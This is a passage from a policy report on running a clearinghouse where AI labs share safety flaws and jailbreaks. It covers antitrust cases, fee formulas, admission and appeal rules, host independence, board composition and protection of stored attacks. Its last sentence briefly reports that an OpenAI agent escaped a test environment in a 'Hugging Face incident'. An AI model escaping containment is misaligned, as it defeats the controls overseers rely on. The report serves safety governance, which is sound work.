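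Safety information differs from patents in two ways. Anyone can read a patent, and the licence only gives permission to use it, whereas nobody can take back a warning once someone has read it. Patent owners also expect to earn money from their inventions, while labs that report flaws mostly want to reduce a risk they share. For a clearinghouse, the three words could mean the following:

- *Fair.* The clearinghouse doesn't exploit a recipient's need for warnings. It can ask for safety reports and audits, but not for shares in the company or a promise to stay out of a market.
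- *Reasonable.* The fee covers part of the cost of running the service and doesn't depend on what a warning is worth. A lab might pay millions to avoid a disaster, and the only source of a warning could charge almost that much.
- *Non-discriminatory.* Users in the same position get the same information at the same time for the same fee. Any difference needs an objective reason, such as weak security.

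### How a closed circle can break the law

The leading American case involved the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that pooled their reports and agreed not to sell them to outsiders. A newspaper could join without paying unless it competed with a member. If that member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote, offer the member any exclusive news services it had, and pay 10% of everything AP had collected from members in the same local market since 1900. According to the US Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), a new morning paper in New York would have had to pay about $1.4 million.

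The Court found these rules illegal on their face, whether or not they had already shut anyone out. AP argued that newspapers could manage without its reports because other agencies also sold news. The Court rejected this argument because a group of competitors can break the law by putting outsiders at a disadvantage, even if what it withholds isn't essential. The six labs therefore couldn't defend a closed clearinghouse just by showing that outsiders might find the same flaws themselves.

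AP could still choose its members under the trial court's judgment, which the US Department of Justice has published. The court objected to letting members set conditions for their own competitors and to letting AP consider how a new member would affect competition with existing ones. A clearinghouse can avoid both problems by taking admission decisions away from its members and basing them on published criteria.

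A later ruling, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), was more lenient toward cooperatives. Northwest bought supplies for about 100 office-supply shops and shared its profits among them. In 1978 it expelled one shop, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost a yearly rebate of about $10,000. The US Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, reasoning that a cooperative needs reasonable rules to work and that excluding a firm doesn't necessarily harm competition. The Court said it would need evidence that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed before treating an expulsion that way.

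A clearinghouse run by the six leading labs could well have both. A court would probably see a security requirement as a reasonable rule that *Northwest* allows, but it would examine more closely one that happened to exclude the members' cheapest competitors.

European law is similar. In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), a case about the Spanish credit register, the European Court of Justice said access should be non-discriminatory "in law and in fact". A lender without access would have less information for judging risk, and new lenders would find it harder to enter the market. The words "in fact" matter for fees, because a price that is the same for everyone can still keep small firms out. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that the EU's guidelines on cooperation apply the same concern to any exchange of strategically important information that covers a large part of the market.

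A clearinghouse with six large labs may illegally disadvantage the firms it excludes if it admits too few, but admitting many makes a working attack more likely to leak. Tiered release eases this conflict because only the original prompts have to stay within a small group.

### The complaint about Project Glasswing

A similar dispute arose in 2026. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected companies access so that they could secure their own software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June and that Anthropic was expanding the programme.

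Madhavi Singh argued in an opinion article, ProMarket's *Project Glasswing*, that the programme might violate the Sherman Act. Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors could not, and the security firm CrowdStrike had access that many smaller security firms lacked. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how it decided which companies ran "critical" infrastructure. When the model or one like it became public, the companies left out would be easier to attack. Singh also worried that partners would use the model to improve their products in ways beyond security, and that exchanging best practices could help them coordinate.

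The legal argument depends on whether the partners acted together. A company that acts alone can usually choose its own customers, and Singh gives no evidence that Google or CrowdStrike helped decide who else could join. Anthropic also had a good reason to limit access at first, since each additional user made it more likely that an attacker would obtain the model. No competition authority seems to have brought a case. But the complaint about unclear criteria is fair even if the programme was legal, and it would be more serious for a clearinghouse because competitors would set it up together.

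European governments and banks had a related complaint. Payment Expert (2026) reported that European banks feared being left without the defensive information available to American firms. According to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*, the European Commission met Anthropic and looked for a way to let European banks and companies test their security with Mythos. OpenAI then offered European banks GPT-5.5. Competition between suppliers gave the banks an alternative, which they wouldn't have if a clearinghouse were the only source of a warning.

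### The closest template: insurance

Insurers need past claims to estimate risks, and a small insurer has too few customers to produce reliable figures. For many years, the EU allowed insurers to pool this information under a block exemption, a regulation that declares a whole category of agreements lawful if they meet certain conditions. The last version was the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 267/2010* (2010). Its main conditions for shared data would translate to AI roughly like this:

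| Condition for insurers | Equivalent for a safety clearinghouse |
|---|---|
| The data doesn't identify any insurer or insured party. | Statistics don't identify any lab or customer. |
| The data carries a statement that it is non-binding, and insurers don't agree to follow it. | Fixes are advice, and each lab decides alone whether to use them. |
| The data says nothing about the prices insurers charge, and claims tables leave out their running costs and expected profits. | Alerts and statistics leave out prices, computing costs and launch plans. |
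| Any insurer can get the data on reasonable, affordable and non-discriminatory terms, even if it isn't yet active in that market. | Any developer can apply, including one that hasn't launched a product. |
| Consumer and customer organisations get the same terms if they make a precise request for a good reason, unless public security justifies a refusal. | Consumer groups and business customers can request statistics and general lessons, but not working attacks. |

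The word "affordable" adds a requirement to FRAND, because a fee can be a reasonable share of the costs and still be more than a new firm can pay.

The regulation did not limit the market share of insurers that pooled their claims data. The European Commission reasoned that large insurers could often produce reliable figures from their own records, while small ones and newcomers couldn't. Including the large ones therefore helped competition. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI. A lab with hundreds of millions of users sees far more attacks than a start-up, so the start-up gains more from pooling.

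The insurance template has an important gap, because its public-security exception allowed data to be withheld only from consumer and customer organisations. The Commission had in mind information such as the security systems of nuclear plants or weaknesses in flood defences. An insurer that asked for the data was entitled to it, however badly it protected its files. This rule was acceptable for old claims statistics but would be reckless for jailbreak prompts. A clearinghouse could follow the insurance conditions closely for its statistics and add security requirements for its alerts.

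### Why the exemption lapsed

The European Commission let the exemption expire on March 31, 2017 because it considered the exemption unnecessary, not because it had found that pooling claims data was harmful. Under the two tests in the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2016)153* (2016), insurers had to show that they needed to cooperate more than other industries did, and that they needed a special regulation to protect that cooperation. The Commission accepted the first point for claims data, since no insurer seemed to have enough of its own. It doubted the second because its general guidelines on information exchange already explained what firms could do.

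Insurers objected that their lawyers would become more cautious and that large insurers, which could manage with their own data, might stop sharing it with small ones. The Commission had asked them to estimate the cost of losing the exemption, but most gave no figures. The Commission concluded that firms were unlikely to abandon cooperation they described as essential. In December 2016 it confirmed that the exemption would lapse, according to Orrick's *European Commission Confirms Insurance Block Exemption Regulation Not to Be Renewed*.

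AI labs can't rely on the same reasoning. The guidelines that the European Commission quoted said that exchanging aggregated data was unlikely to restrict competition "unless it takes place in a tight oligopoly", and six frontier labs probably are one. The guidelines' reassurance to insurers also concerned statistics, which labs need less urgently than warnings about individual flaws. The labs therefore have a better case for special rules than the insurers did in 2016. But they should provide the evidence that the insurers didn't, such as a list of warnings they withheld for legal reasons and the harm that followed.

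The expired regulation is still a useful checklist because its access conditions resemble those in *Asnef-Equifax*. But a clearinghouse that meets the regulation's conditions today gets no automatic protection.

### Charging newcomers a fair share

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, is an example of how to divide costs when firms join at different times. Companies that register the same substance must share safety studies and submit data jointly. Early registrants have often paid for expensive tests and could overcharge latecomers, who can't sell the substance without the results. According to the preamble to the cost-sharing rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, data sharing had fallen short of expectations and small and medium-sized firms had suffered most.

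The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016), which remains in force, is meant to prevent this. Data-sharing agreements must itemise and justify costs, and must adjust every firm's share when new firms join, according to HBW Insight's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties* (2016). Newcomers can ask for a breakdown of study and administrative costs, and firms pay only for the information they need for their own registration, according to AgroPages' *EU clarifies REACH data-sharing principles* (2016).

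Suppose four labs split the $1.2 million cost of a set of biology tests, paying $300,000 each. If a fifth lab wants to use the tests a year later, it pays an equal share of $240,000, and each of the first four gets $60,000 back. The trial court found that AP's entry charge instead compensated members for facing a stronger competitor. A newcomer to the clearinghouse should help pay for tests it will use, but not for the loss of the members' head start or for alerts it never received.

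The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits what suppliers can charge small users for data. Its pricing rules cover companies that EU law obliges to share data with other businesses, so they wouldn't bind a voluntary clearinghouse. The act as adopted in 2023 requires compensation to be reasonable and non-discriminatory. The price can reflect the cost of making the data available and the investment in collecting it, and can include a profit margin. But small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research organisations generally pay no more than the direct cost of formatting, storing and sending the data. The supplier also has to explain how it calculated the price.

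A clearinghouse could adopt the limit for small users and the duty to explain. It has less reason to charge a margin, because the contributors gave it the information for free.

### Dividing a $6 million bill

Suppose the clearinghouse costs $6 million a year and has 20 users: six large labs, four medium-sized developers and ten small ones. The simplest method charges each user $300,000 a year. A weighted method gives each large user a weight of 10, each medium user 3 and each small user 0.5. The weights add up to 6 × 10 + 4 × 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 77, so a user with weight *w* pays $6,000,000 × *w*/77 a year.

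| Users | Equal share | Weight | Weighted fee | Group's share of the weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 large | $300,000 | 10 | $779,000 | 78% |
| 4 medium | $300,000 | 3 | $234,000 | 16% |
| 10 small | $300,000 | 0.5 | $39,000 | 6% |

Splitting the cost equally treats everyone the same in law, but it probably burdens small companies more than large ones. A start-up with 15 employees might have to give up two engineers to pay $300,000, while a frontier lab would hardly notice the expense.

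With these invented costs, the weighted fees pass two tests that economists often use to detect subsidies, which gives the clearinghouse an answer if large labs object that they might be subsidising their competitors. The first test is whether any group pays more than it would for a service of its own. If the clearinghouse would still cost $5.6 million serving only the six large labs, each would pay $933,000 instead of $779,000, so including the others saves them money. The second test is whether any user pays less than the extra cost it causes. If checking and serving a small user costs $20,000 a year, its $39,000 fee more than covers that.

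Both methods raise $6 million if everybody stays, but they are vulnerable to different users leaving. With equal shares, the small users may leave. If all ten did, the other ten would have to pay $600,000 each, and the medium-sized developers might then leave as well. Under the weighted method, small users contribute so little that the clearinghouse could let all ten in for free by raising the large labs' fee to $833,000 and the medium-sized developers' fee to $250,000. But if one large lab left, the clearinghouse would lose 13% of its income, compared with 5% under equal shares.

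That gives large payers influence, even if nobody makes an explicit threat. Staff who know that one lab supplies $779,000 may hesitate to report it for ignoring a deadline. The problem is much worse when money also buys votes, as it did at AP. Its members got an extra vote in board elections for every $25 of AP bonds they owned. In 1942, 99 of its 1,247 members owned more than half the bonds, and bondholders' votes decided who sat on the board. The board set everyone's fees, and members had no right to challenge them.

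The weighted method is better if the clearinghouse separates fees from votes. The clearinghouse should also require users to give a year's notice before they stop paying, and build a reserve of about $1.6 million, enough to replace two large labs' fees for a year.

The clearinghouse also has to decide which developers count as large. Revenue is a sensible measure, but recent figures can be commercially sensitive, so an outside accountant should check them and tell the clearinghouse only which band applies. A developer's fee would more than triple if it moved from medium to large, so the clearinghouse should spread the increase over several years. A lab's fee shouldn't depend on how many flaws it reports. A charge per report would discourage reporting, and a discount on an invoice could reveal that the lab had recently sent a report.

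### Hard cases

Existing members can object to admitting start-ups with nothing to contribute, because the start-ups would get warnings for which others bore the cost and risk. Someone could also found a company just to get hold of attacks. But a new developer has few users and a small testing team, so it has little to report and could learn a lot from the warnings. One compromise, drawn from the insurance regulation, is to give a newcomer the data now in return for a promise to supply its own claims data if it enters the market. A clearinghouse could admit start-ups on the same basis and exempt them from any contribution rule for two years. To keep out fake companies, it could require a working model and proof of who owns the business.

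Open-weight developers get less use from a warning because they can't update copies already downloaded, though it can still help with their next models. They may also reveal an attack by publishing the training data or filter they built to stop it. But open models compete with the large labs on price, so excluding all their developers would look much like AP's rules. The clearinghouse should admit these developers on the usual terms and require them to delay publishing anything that describes an unfixed attack.

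Academics outside the labs can check the clearinghouse's conclusions, find flaws that labs missed and say things that members would rather not hear. But their careers depend on publishing, and university computers are often less secure than a lab's. They usually need old cases more than live ones, so the clearinghouse could give approved researchers the records of repaired flaws and allow access to a live flaw only for a specific project, on the clearinghouse's computers. It should have 30 days to remove dangerous details from a paper, but no power to block a conclusion, because it could then make silence a condition of access.

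**Foreign labs.** A flaw in a widely used Chinese or French model can harm people in any country, and excluding foreign firms gives domestic ones an advantage. But a lab's government might demand its files, and export rules can forbid a transfer. These rules can change quickly. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reported that in June the US government used an export-control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The clearinghouse has to obey such orders, but it shouldn't let members add bans of their own. It can ask all applicants, foreign or domestic, whether the law allows them to keep a warning confidential. If members accuse an applicant of copying their models, an independent investigator should examine the evidence, because those members also compete with the applicant.

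Firms with weak security may also have the worst safeguards on their models and need warnings most. But one careless recipient can undo everyone else's precautions. If a firm with a 20% chance of leaking an attack joins six labs with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 6% to 1 − 0.99⁶ × 0.8, or about 25%. The clearinghouse can reduce this risk by giving the firm the defence without the attack. Its analysts could test the firm's model, report only whether it failed, and help to install a filter. The firm then depends on the clearinghouse's analysts, who may be slow, but its users don't have to wait for protection until the firm improves its security.

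### Admission, refusal and appeal

An applicant should be able to predict the decision from the published rules. Reasonable criteria for receiving alerts would be:

1. The applicant develops, hosts or tests AI models, and can explain how it would use a warning to reduce harm.
2. It passes an outside security check for the level of information it wants.
3. It names a person and a deputy to receive alerts.
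4. It accepts the limits on use and the audits.
5. It promises to report its own serious flaws when it finds any.
6. It pays the fee for its size or qualifies for a waiver.

The security standard needs particular care, because if only the six largest labs can afford to meet it, access is discriminatory in practice. The original transcript of an attack might justify requiring a separate network and background checks on staff, but a general description of the attack probably doesn't.

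The clearinghouse should refuse an applicant only if the applicant fails one of these criteria, gave false information, has seriously broken the rules before, or can't legally receive the material. The rules should also state that an applicant's effect on competition with the members is irrelevant, as AP's rules had to after the judgment. The same applies to an applicant's nationality, public criticism of members and decision to publish model weights. Members can report facts about an applicant's security, but they shouldn't vote on its admission or see its application.

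If the clearinghouse refuses an application, it should do so within 30 days, name the criterion the applicant failed and explain how to meet it. The applicant could then appeal to a panel of three people with no financial ties to any member, and the panel would have another 30 days to decide. If someone leaks an attack, the clearinghouse has to suspend them immediately, but it should hear their side within ten days.

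American antitrust law doesn't generally require any of this. In *Northwest*, the US Supreme Court said that a fair hearing doesn't affect whether an exclusion is legal. Written reasons are still useful evidence, because a clearinghouse that records them at the time can more easily answer a claim that they were a pretext. Pacific claimed that Northwest's stated reason was a pretext for punishing a competitor, and the Court said such a motive might be "more troubling".

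Procedure would matter more if Congress gave the clearinghouse an antitrust exemption. In *Northwest*, the Court distinguished the earlier case of *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), in which the exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to an outside broker without giving the broker notice, a reason or a hearing. Securities law let the exchange regulate its members, but the Court held that this authority didn't shield fundamentally unfair treatment from antitrust law. Labs that ask for an exemption would therefore probably need to offer a proper appeal process.

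Suppose a seventh company, G, applies to join in early December 2026, before lab B reports its flaw. G has 20 employees, sells a cheap chatbot and has no flaws to report. Lab C complains that G is taking its customers, but the clearinghouse ignores the complaint. It admits G at the small user's fee of $39,000, so G gets the edited alert on January 13 along with the six labs. G's filter fails the test, and G asks for the original transcript. The clearinghouse refuses because G keeps confidential files on employees' laptops. G appeals and loses, but the clearinghouse's analysts test G's repaired filter on its behalf. G can ask for the transcript again once it has somewhere safer to keep it.

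## Keeping the intermediary independent and secure

Company G lost its appeal over the transcript and must take the clearinghouse's word that lab C's complaint did not influence the decision. Lab B has to trust the same staff with information about a flaw that its competitors could use against it. Neither company can observe how the clearinghouse operates, so a promise of neutrality gives them little assurance unless an outsider can check it.

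### What an outsider can check

An auditor could test neutrality by looking for these conditions:

| Condition | What the auditor examines | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the market | Shares, job offers and contracts that link the host, its directors or its staff to AI developers | An analyst owns shares in lab A |
| No control by contributors | Who made each decision on admission, severity and release, and whether any lab could have blocked it | Lab C's engineer rates the flaws in G's chatbot |
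| No commercial reuse | A record of every use of the data, compared with the permitted purposes | The host trains a filter on the attacks and sells it |

An organisation that passes all these tests can still make bad decisions, but the tests reveal conflicts of interest before anyone acts on them. This matters because bias in a single technical judgement is hard to prove afterwards.

### How a rival captured a safety body

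*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows what can happen when contributors make the technical judgements. The society (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most American states had adopted as law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

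John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The scheme went as follows:

1. James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. The letter didn't mention Hydrolevel.
2. ASME's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, as they normally would.
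3. The chairman drafted a reply that implied such devices were unsafe. An ASME employee signed it on the society's letterhead, and the full committee never considered it.
4. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, although the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The men had acted with apparent authority, meaning outsiders reasonably believed they spoke for ASME. The Court reasoned that a body with so much influence over companies' fortunes should have a strong incentive to stop its agents from abusing that influence.

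The same thing could happen at a clearinghouse. Suppose an engineer from lab C chairs its panel on biological jailbreaks. C's sales team asks the clearinghouse whether a filter that judges each message on its own is adequate, the engineer drafts a reply saying no, and C shows it to G's customers. The reply might even be accurate. To prevent this, the clearinghouse should have its own staff answer such questions, require two of them to sign each answer, and send it to all members at the same time. Any company whose product the answer obviously affects should be able to respond before it is sent.

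### The EU's conditions for data intermediaries

The EU has already written neutrality rules for companies that connect data holders with data users. Article 12 of the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, includes these conditions:

- The intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes, and must run the service through a separate legal entity.
- Its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys its other services.
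- It may use records of customers' activity, such as when they connected and for how long, only to develop the service, which includes detecting fraud and improving security.
- It may offer extra tools such as anonymisation only if the data holder asks for them or approves.
- Access must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, including on price.
- It must tell data holders without delay about unauthorised access to their non-personal data.
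- It must give competitively sensitive information the highest level of security, and keep a log of its activity.

These rules probably wouldn't bind an AI clearinghouse, because the act's definition excludes services that only a closed group uses, and services that substantially transform data before licensing it to others without connecting them to the data's suppliers. They are still a good checklist. The rule on activity records is easy to overlook, but it matters because an intermediary that knew lab B's engineers had logged in eleven times in a week would know that B had a serious problem.

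In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the regime in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Intermediaries could choose whether to register, and could keep their other business in the same company if they separated the functions. These changes might help small data companies grow. A clearinghouse for six rivals should keep the stricter 2022 rule and be a separate company, because an outsider can check a separate company's accounts and contracts much more easily than a division between departments.

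### Choosing a host

**A government agency** has no product to sell and may be able to offer legal protection. But a lab will hesitate to report its problems to an agency that could punish it, which is why the FAA had NASA run its reporting system. An agency's priorities can also change after an election, and foreign labs may refuse to take part. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body testing frontier models could become part of the intelligence services, because its findings will have national-security value. They want to define which findings are classified before any arrive, because otherwise classification expands. Classification could also prevent a clearinghouse from warning labs. If an agency classified B's flaw, the engineers who need to fix it might not be allowed to read about it.

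**An industry non-profit** such as the Frontier Model Forum already has the labs' trust and their lawyers' approval. But the contributors can usually choose its board, set its budget and close it, so outsiders like G have no reason to believe it will treat them equally.

**A university or research contractor** usually has no product that competes with the labs. Universities depend on publishing, though, and many receive research funding from the companies involved. A contractor is better at keeping secrets but answers to whoever pays for the contract. Either might struggle to hire people who can reproduce an attack on a frontier model.

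**An evaluator**, meaning an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, has those people. But labs that submit a flaw to it are revealing that flaw to the organisation that tests them. Even if the evaluator kept its testing separate from its handling of submissions, its staff couldn't forget what they had read when they next tested lab B. It may also depend on the labs for money and access to their models.

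Of these four, a research contractor seems the best fit, with evaluators hired for particular technical jobs. The US car industry offers some evidence that this can work.

### The carmakers' partnership

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018. Its members are competing carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, operates PARTS as an independent third party.

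The carmakers tell MITRE which safety features each vehicle has. NHTSA supplies police crash reports from participating states, and MITRE matches the two using vehicle identification numbers. Carmakers don't see one another's data, and the published results combine data from all the carmakers without naming any of them. A governance board of carmakers and government representatives agrees on what to study and approves results before release.

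The first study, in 2022, covered 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers. Cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front, and 53% fewer such crashes with injuries. For cars with the warning alone, the overall reduction was only 16%. No single company could easily have produced such reliable estimates, because serious crashes involving any one system are rare.

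A second study, in January 2025, covered about 98 million vehicles and found that automatic braking had improved. It prevented 46% of these crashes in cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% in those from 2021–2023. Out of 1,000 crashes that would have happened without the technology, 540 still happened with the older systems and 480 with the newer ones, a drop of 11%.

The obvious weakness of the approval rule is that carmakers could use it to suppress a bad result. They don't seem to have done so with pedestrian braking. The 2022 study reported no statistically significant benefit from it, and the 2025 study found a modest 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. But outsiders can't see which studies the board declined to start.

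PARTS is a good model for an AI clearinghouse's statistics but a poor one for its alerts. It published its first results on 2015 cars seven years later, which is too slow for alerts, and a board of competitors can't be allowed to vote on whether to send an urgent warning. Contributors could reasonably check that a statistic doesn't expose them, but they shouldn't be able to block it because it is embarrassing.

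### Assessors inside the labs

Some evaluators now work inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

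METR therefore has people inside two competing labs, and might notice that both have the same flaw. A clearinghouse built on this access would include problems that a lab never submits. But if METR's staff carried what they learned at OpenAI to Anthropic, METR would become the hub between two competitors without any of the rules that a clearinghouse needs. The labs also gave METR access so that it could assess them, and they would probably show less to an assessor who might pass information to a rival.

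Embedded assessors would be more useful as inspectors. A clearinghouse can't tell whether lab C found only the three flaws it submitted or hid others. An assessor at C could compare a sample of its internal records with its submissions and report only whether they match. The assessor could also confirm that C had restricted an alert to its safety staff. This would work only if every lab accepted an assessor on similar terms, and labs are far from doing so today. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers generally get access at a company's discretion, for one release at a time.

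### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The labs may soon have a new body that could host a clearinghouse or compete with one. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the US brokerage firms it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States.

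The White House drafted an executive order for a standards body with federal oversight, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned their own body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

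The fullest account of its planned work is a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to this summary, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
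- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, which would overlap with the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had not settled membership either. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

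No budget is public. Hassabis wrote that the money for expert staff and computing power should "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The authority doesn't appear to have launched yet, and no one has set out what it could do to a lab that ignored its rules.

On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment had no enforcement mechanism. It could still create work for the authority, because someone has to decide who counts as a qualified auditor.

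Supporters of the plan have a reasonable case. Congress has passed nothing, and the White House told the labs to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. The labs also employ many of the people who know how to test these models. A common format for incident reports would make a clearinghouse's work easier, whoever runs it.

Critics object to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations mainly to answer public concern.

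Gomez competes with the three labs, so his accusation should be treated with some caution, and nobody has shown that they intend to exclude anyone. But the structure repeats the conditions behind *Hydrolevel*, because employees of the market leaders would help interpret a safety standard that applies to smaller rivals who had no part in writing it. For example, a rule requiring a filter that only the developer can run could disqualify every open-weight model without mentioning them. The comparison with FINRA also fails without a government supervisor, because a brokerage firm that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

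The clearinghouse should therefore stay separate from the authority. It could use the authority's incident format and auditors, but a lab will be less candid with an organisation that can withhold a certificate. Appointments can also create conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is reportedly among the candidates for the authority's scientific adviser, though some candidates had not yet been approached. If she took the job and stayed at METR, she would have an interest in which auditors the authority certified.

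### Board seats

FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this safeguard can fail through "composition drift", as the public members develop interests of their own.

If the clearinghouse has five independent directors and four from labs, the labs have a 4–3 majority whenever two independent directors miss a meeting. If each independent director has a 10% chance per year of taking a job or consulting contract with a lab, the chance that at least one of the five does so within three years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. One such change would give the labs a 5–4 majority even with every director present.

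The clearinghouse can require a majority of the directors voting on any decision to be independent, so that absences don't leave independent directors outnumbered. To keep directors independent over time, they should declare their interests every year and automatically lose their seats if they accept money from an AI developer. A safer design gives the labs no votes on admission, severity or release. They could still advise on technical questions and vote on the budget, in which they have a legitimate interest because they pay for it.

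### Money that doesn't buy decisions

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because bond issuers paid for their own ratings. They propose separating the work by function, so that companies could pay for shared testing equipment but only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" means. In a clearinghouse, the labs' fees could cover the computers and the analysts who process reports, while a foundation or public grant paid the few people who write the severity scale and the admission rules.

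Another approach is to pay assessors from a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes, so that none of them depends on one company. Miles Brundage of AVERI, the institute that judged the answers in Google DeepMind's double-blind test, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but accepts free use of the labs' models.

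Free use of a model is harder to divert to other purposes than cash, so AVERI's position makes sense. But the evaluator still depends on the lab, because it can't do its job if it loses access to the model. Nguyen and colleagues would cover both money and access in one multi-year agreement so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either. A clearinghouse should do the same, because it needs the labs' models to check whether an attack works on them.

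### Staff, clean teams and lawyers

A clearinghouse will have to hire from the labs because most of the relevant experts work there. New staff should sell any shares in AI developers, including those they have yet to receive, or work only on tasks that don't involve members' reports. They shouldn't handle reports from their former employer for at least a year. If reports are anonymous, only whoever keeps the contributor list can apply this rule.

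Staff on loan from labs are a harder case because they expect to return. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that labs lend engineers to build shared testing tools, which seems fine as long as those engineers never open a report.

The staff who open reports form the clean team. They should have no commercial duties, use separate computers and accounts, and pass on only what a second person has approved. After leaving, they shouldn't work on products or strategy at a lab for a period such as 12 months, by which time most of what they know will be out of date. A longer ban would protect the labs a little more but make recruitment much harder, and some American states restrict such bans.

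Each lab also needs a small clean team to receive alerts. A head of safety who helps decide launch dates is a poor choice for this team, however trustworthy, because nobody could show afterwards which information influenced a launch.

Meetings between labs are probably the riskiest part of the arrangement, because people say things they would never put on a form. The clearinghouse should hold few of them, circulate an agenda beforehand and keep minutes. Its own lawyer should attend, with authority to end the discussion, because a member's lawyer has a duty to that member and may stay quiet if a rival reveals something useful. If someone from lab D mentions that a fix "has to wait for the spring release", the lawyer should stop the meeting, record the remark and remind everyone not to use it. The same rules apply at dinner afterwards, even though the lawyer has usually left by then.

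### Protecting a store of every lab's flaws

Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A clearinghouse would hold records of the models' flaws rather than the models themselves, but an attacker who copied its files in a single break-in would have working methods for attacking six labs' models.

The clearinghouse's best protection is to store little sensitive data. When reports arrive at a steady rate, the average number stored equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each is kept. If labs send 60 reports a year and the clearinghouse deletes the working attack in each after 60 days on average, it holds about 10 attacks at any time (60 × 60/365). If it never deletes them, it holds 180 after three years. Many of these would still help an attacker who reworded them, because fixes for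 jailbreaks are rarely complete.

**Encryption** protects stolen files as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. The clearinghouse should encrypt each report with its own key and divide that key among three officers so that any two can open the file. It can do this with a variant of secret sharing, the method labs could use to add up their figures privately. Suppose the key is the number 7. The clearinghouse draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, at each step. Each officer gets one of the next three points, 11, 15 and 19. Any two officers can redraw the line and trace it back to 7, but one officer alone can't, because a single point fits a line from any starting number. Real systems use much larger numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

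If each of the three officers has a 5% chance per year of falling victim to a hacker or a bribe, independently of the others, the chance is about 14% that at least one does and about 0.7% that two or more do. Requiring two officers to be available whenever an analyst needs the file causes some delay.

The clearinghouse also has to be careful about where it stores files. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also rent out servers, so using one of them as a cloud provider would put other labs' secrets on a competitor's machines. The clearinghouse should use its own machines or keep the encryption keys from the provider. It should also test attacks on a separate network, because agents can escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

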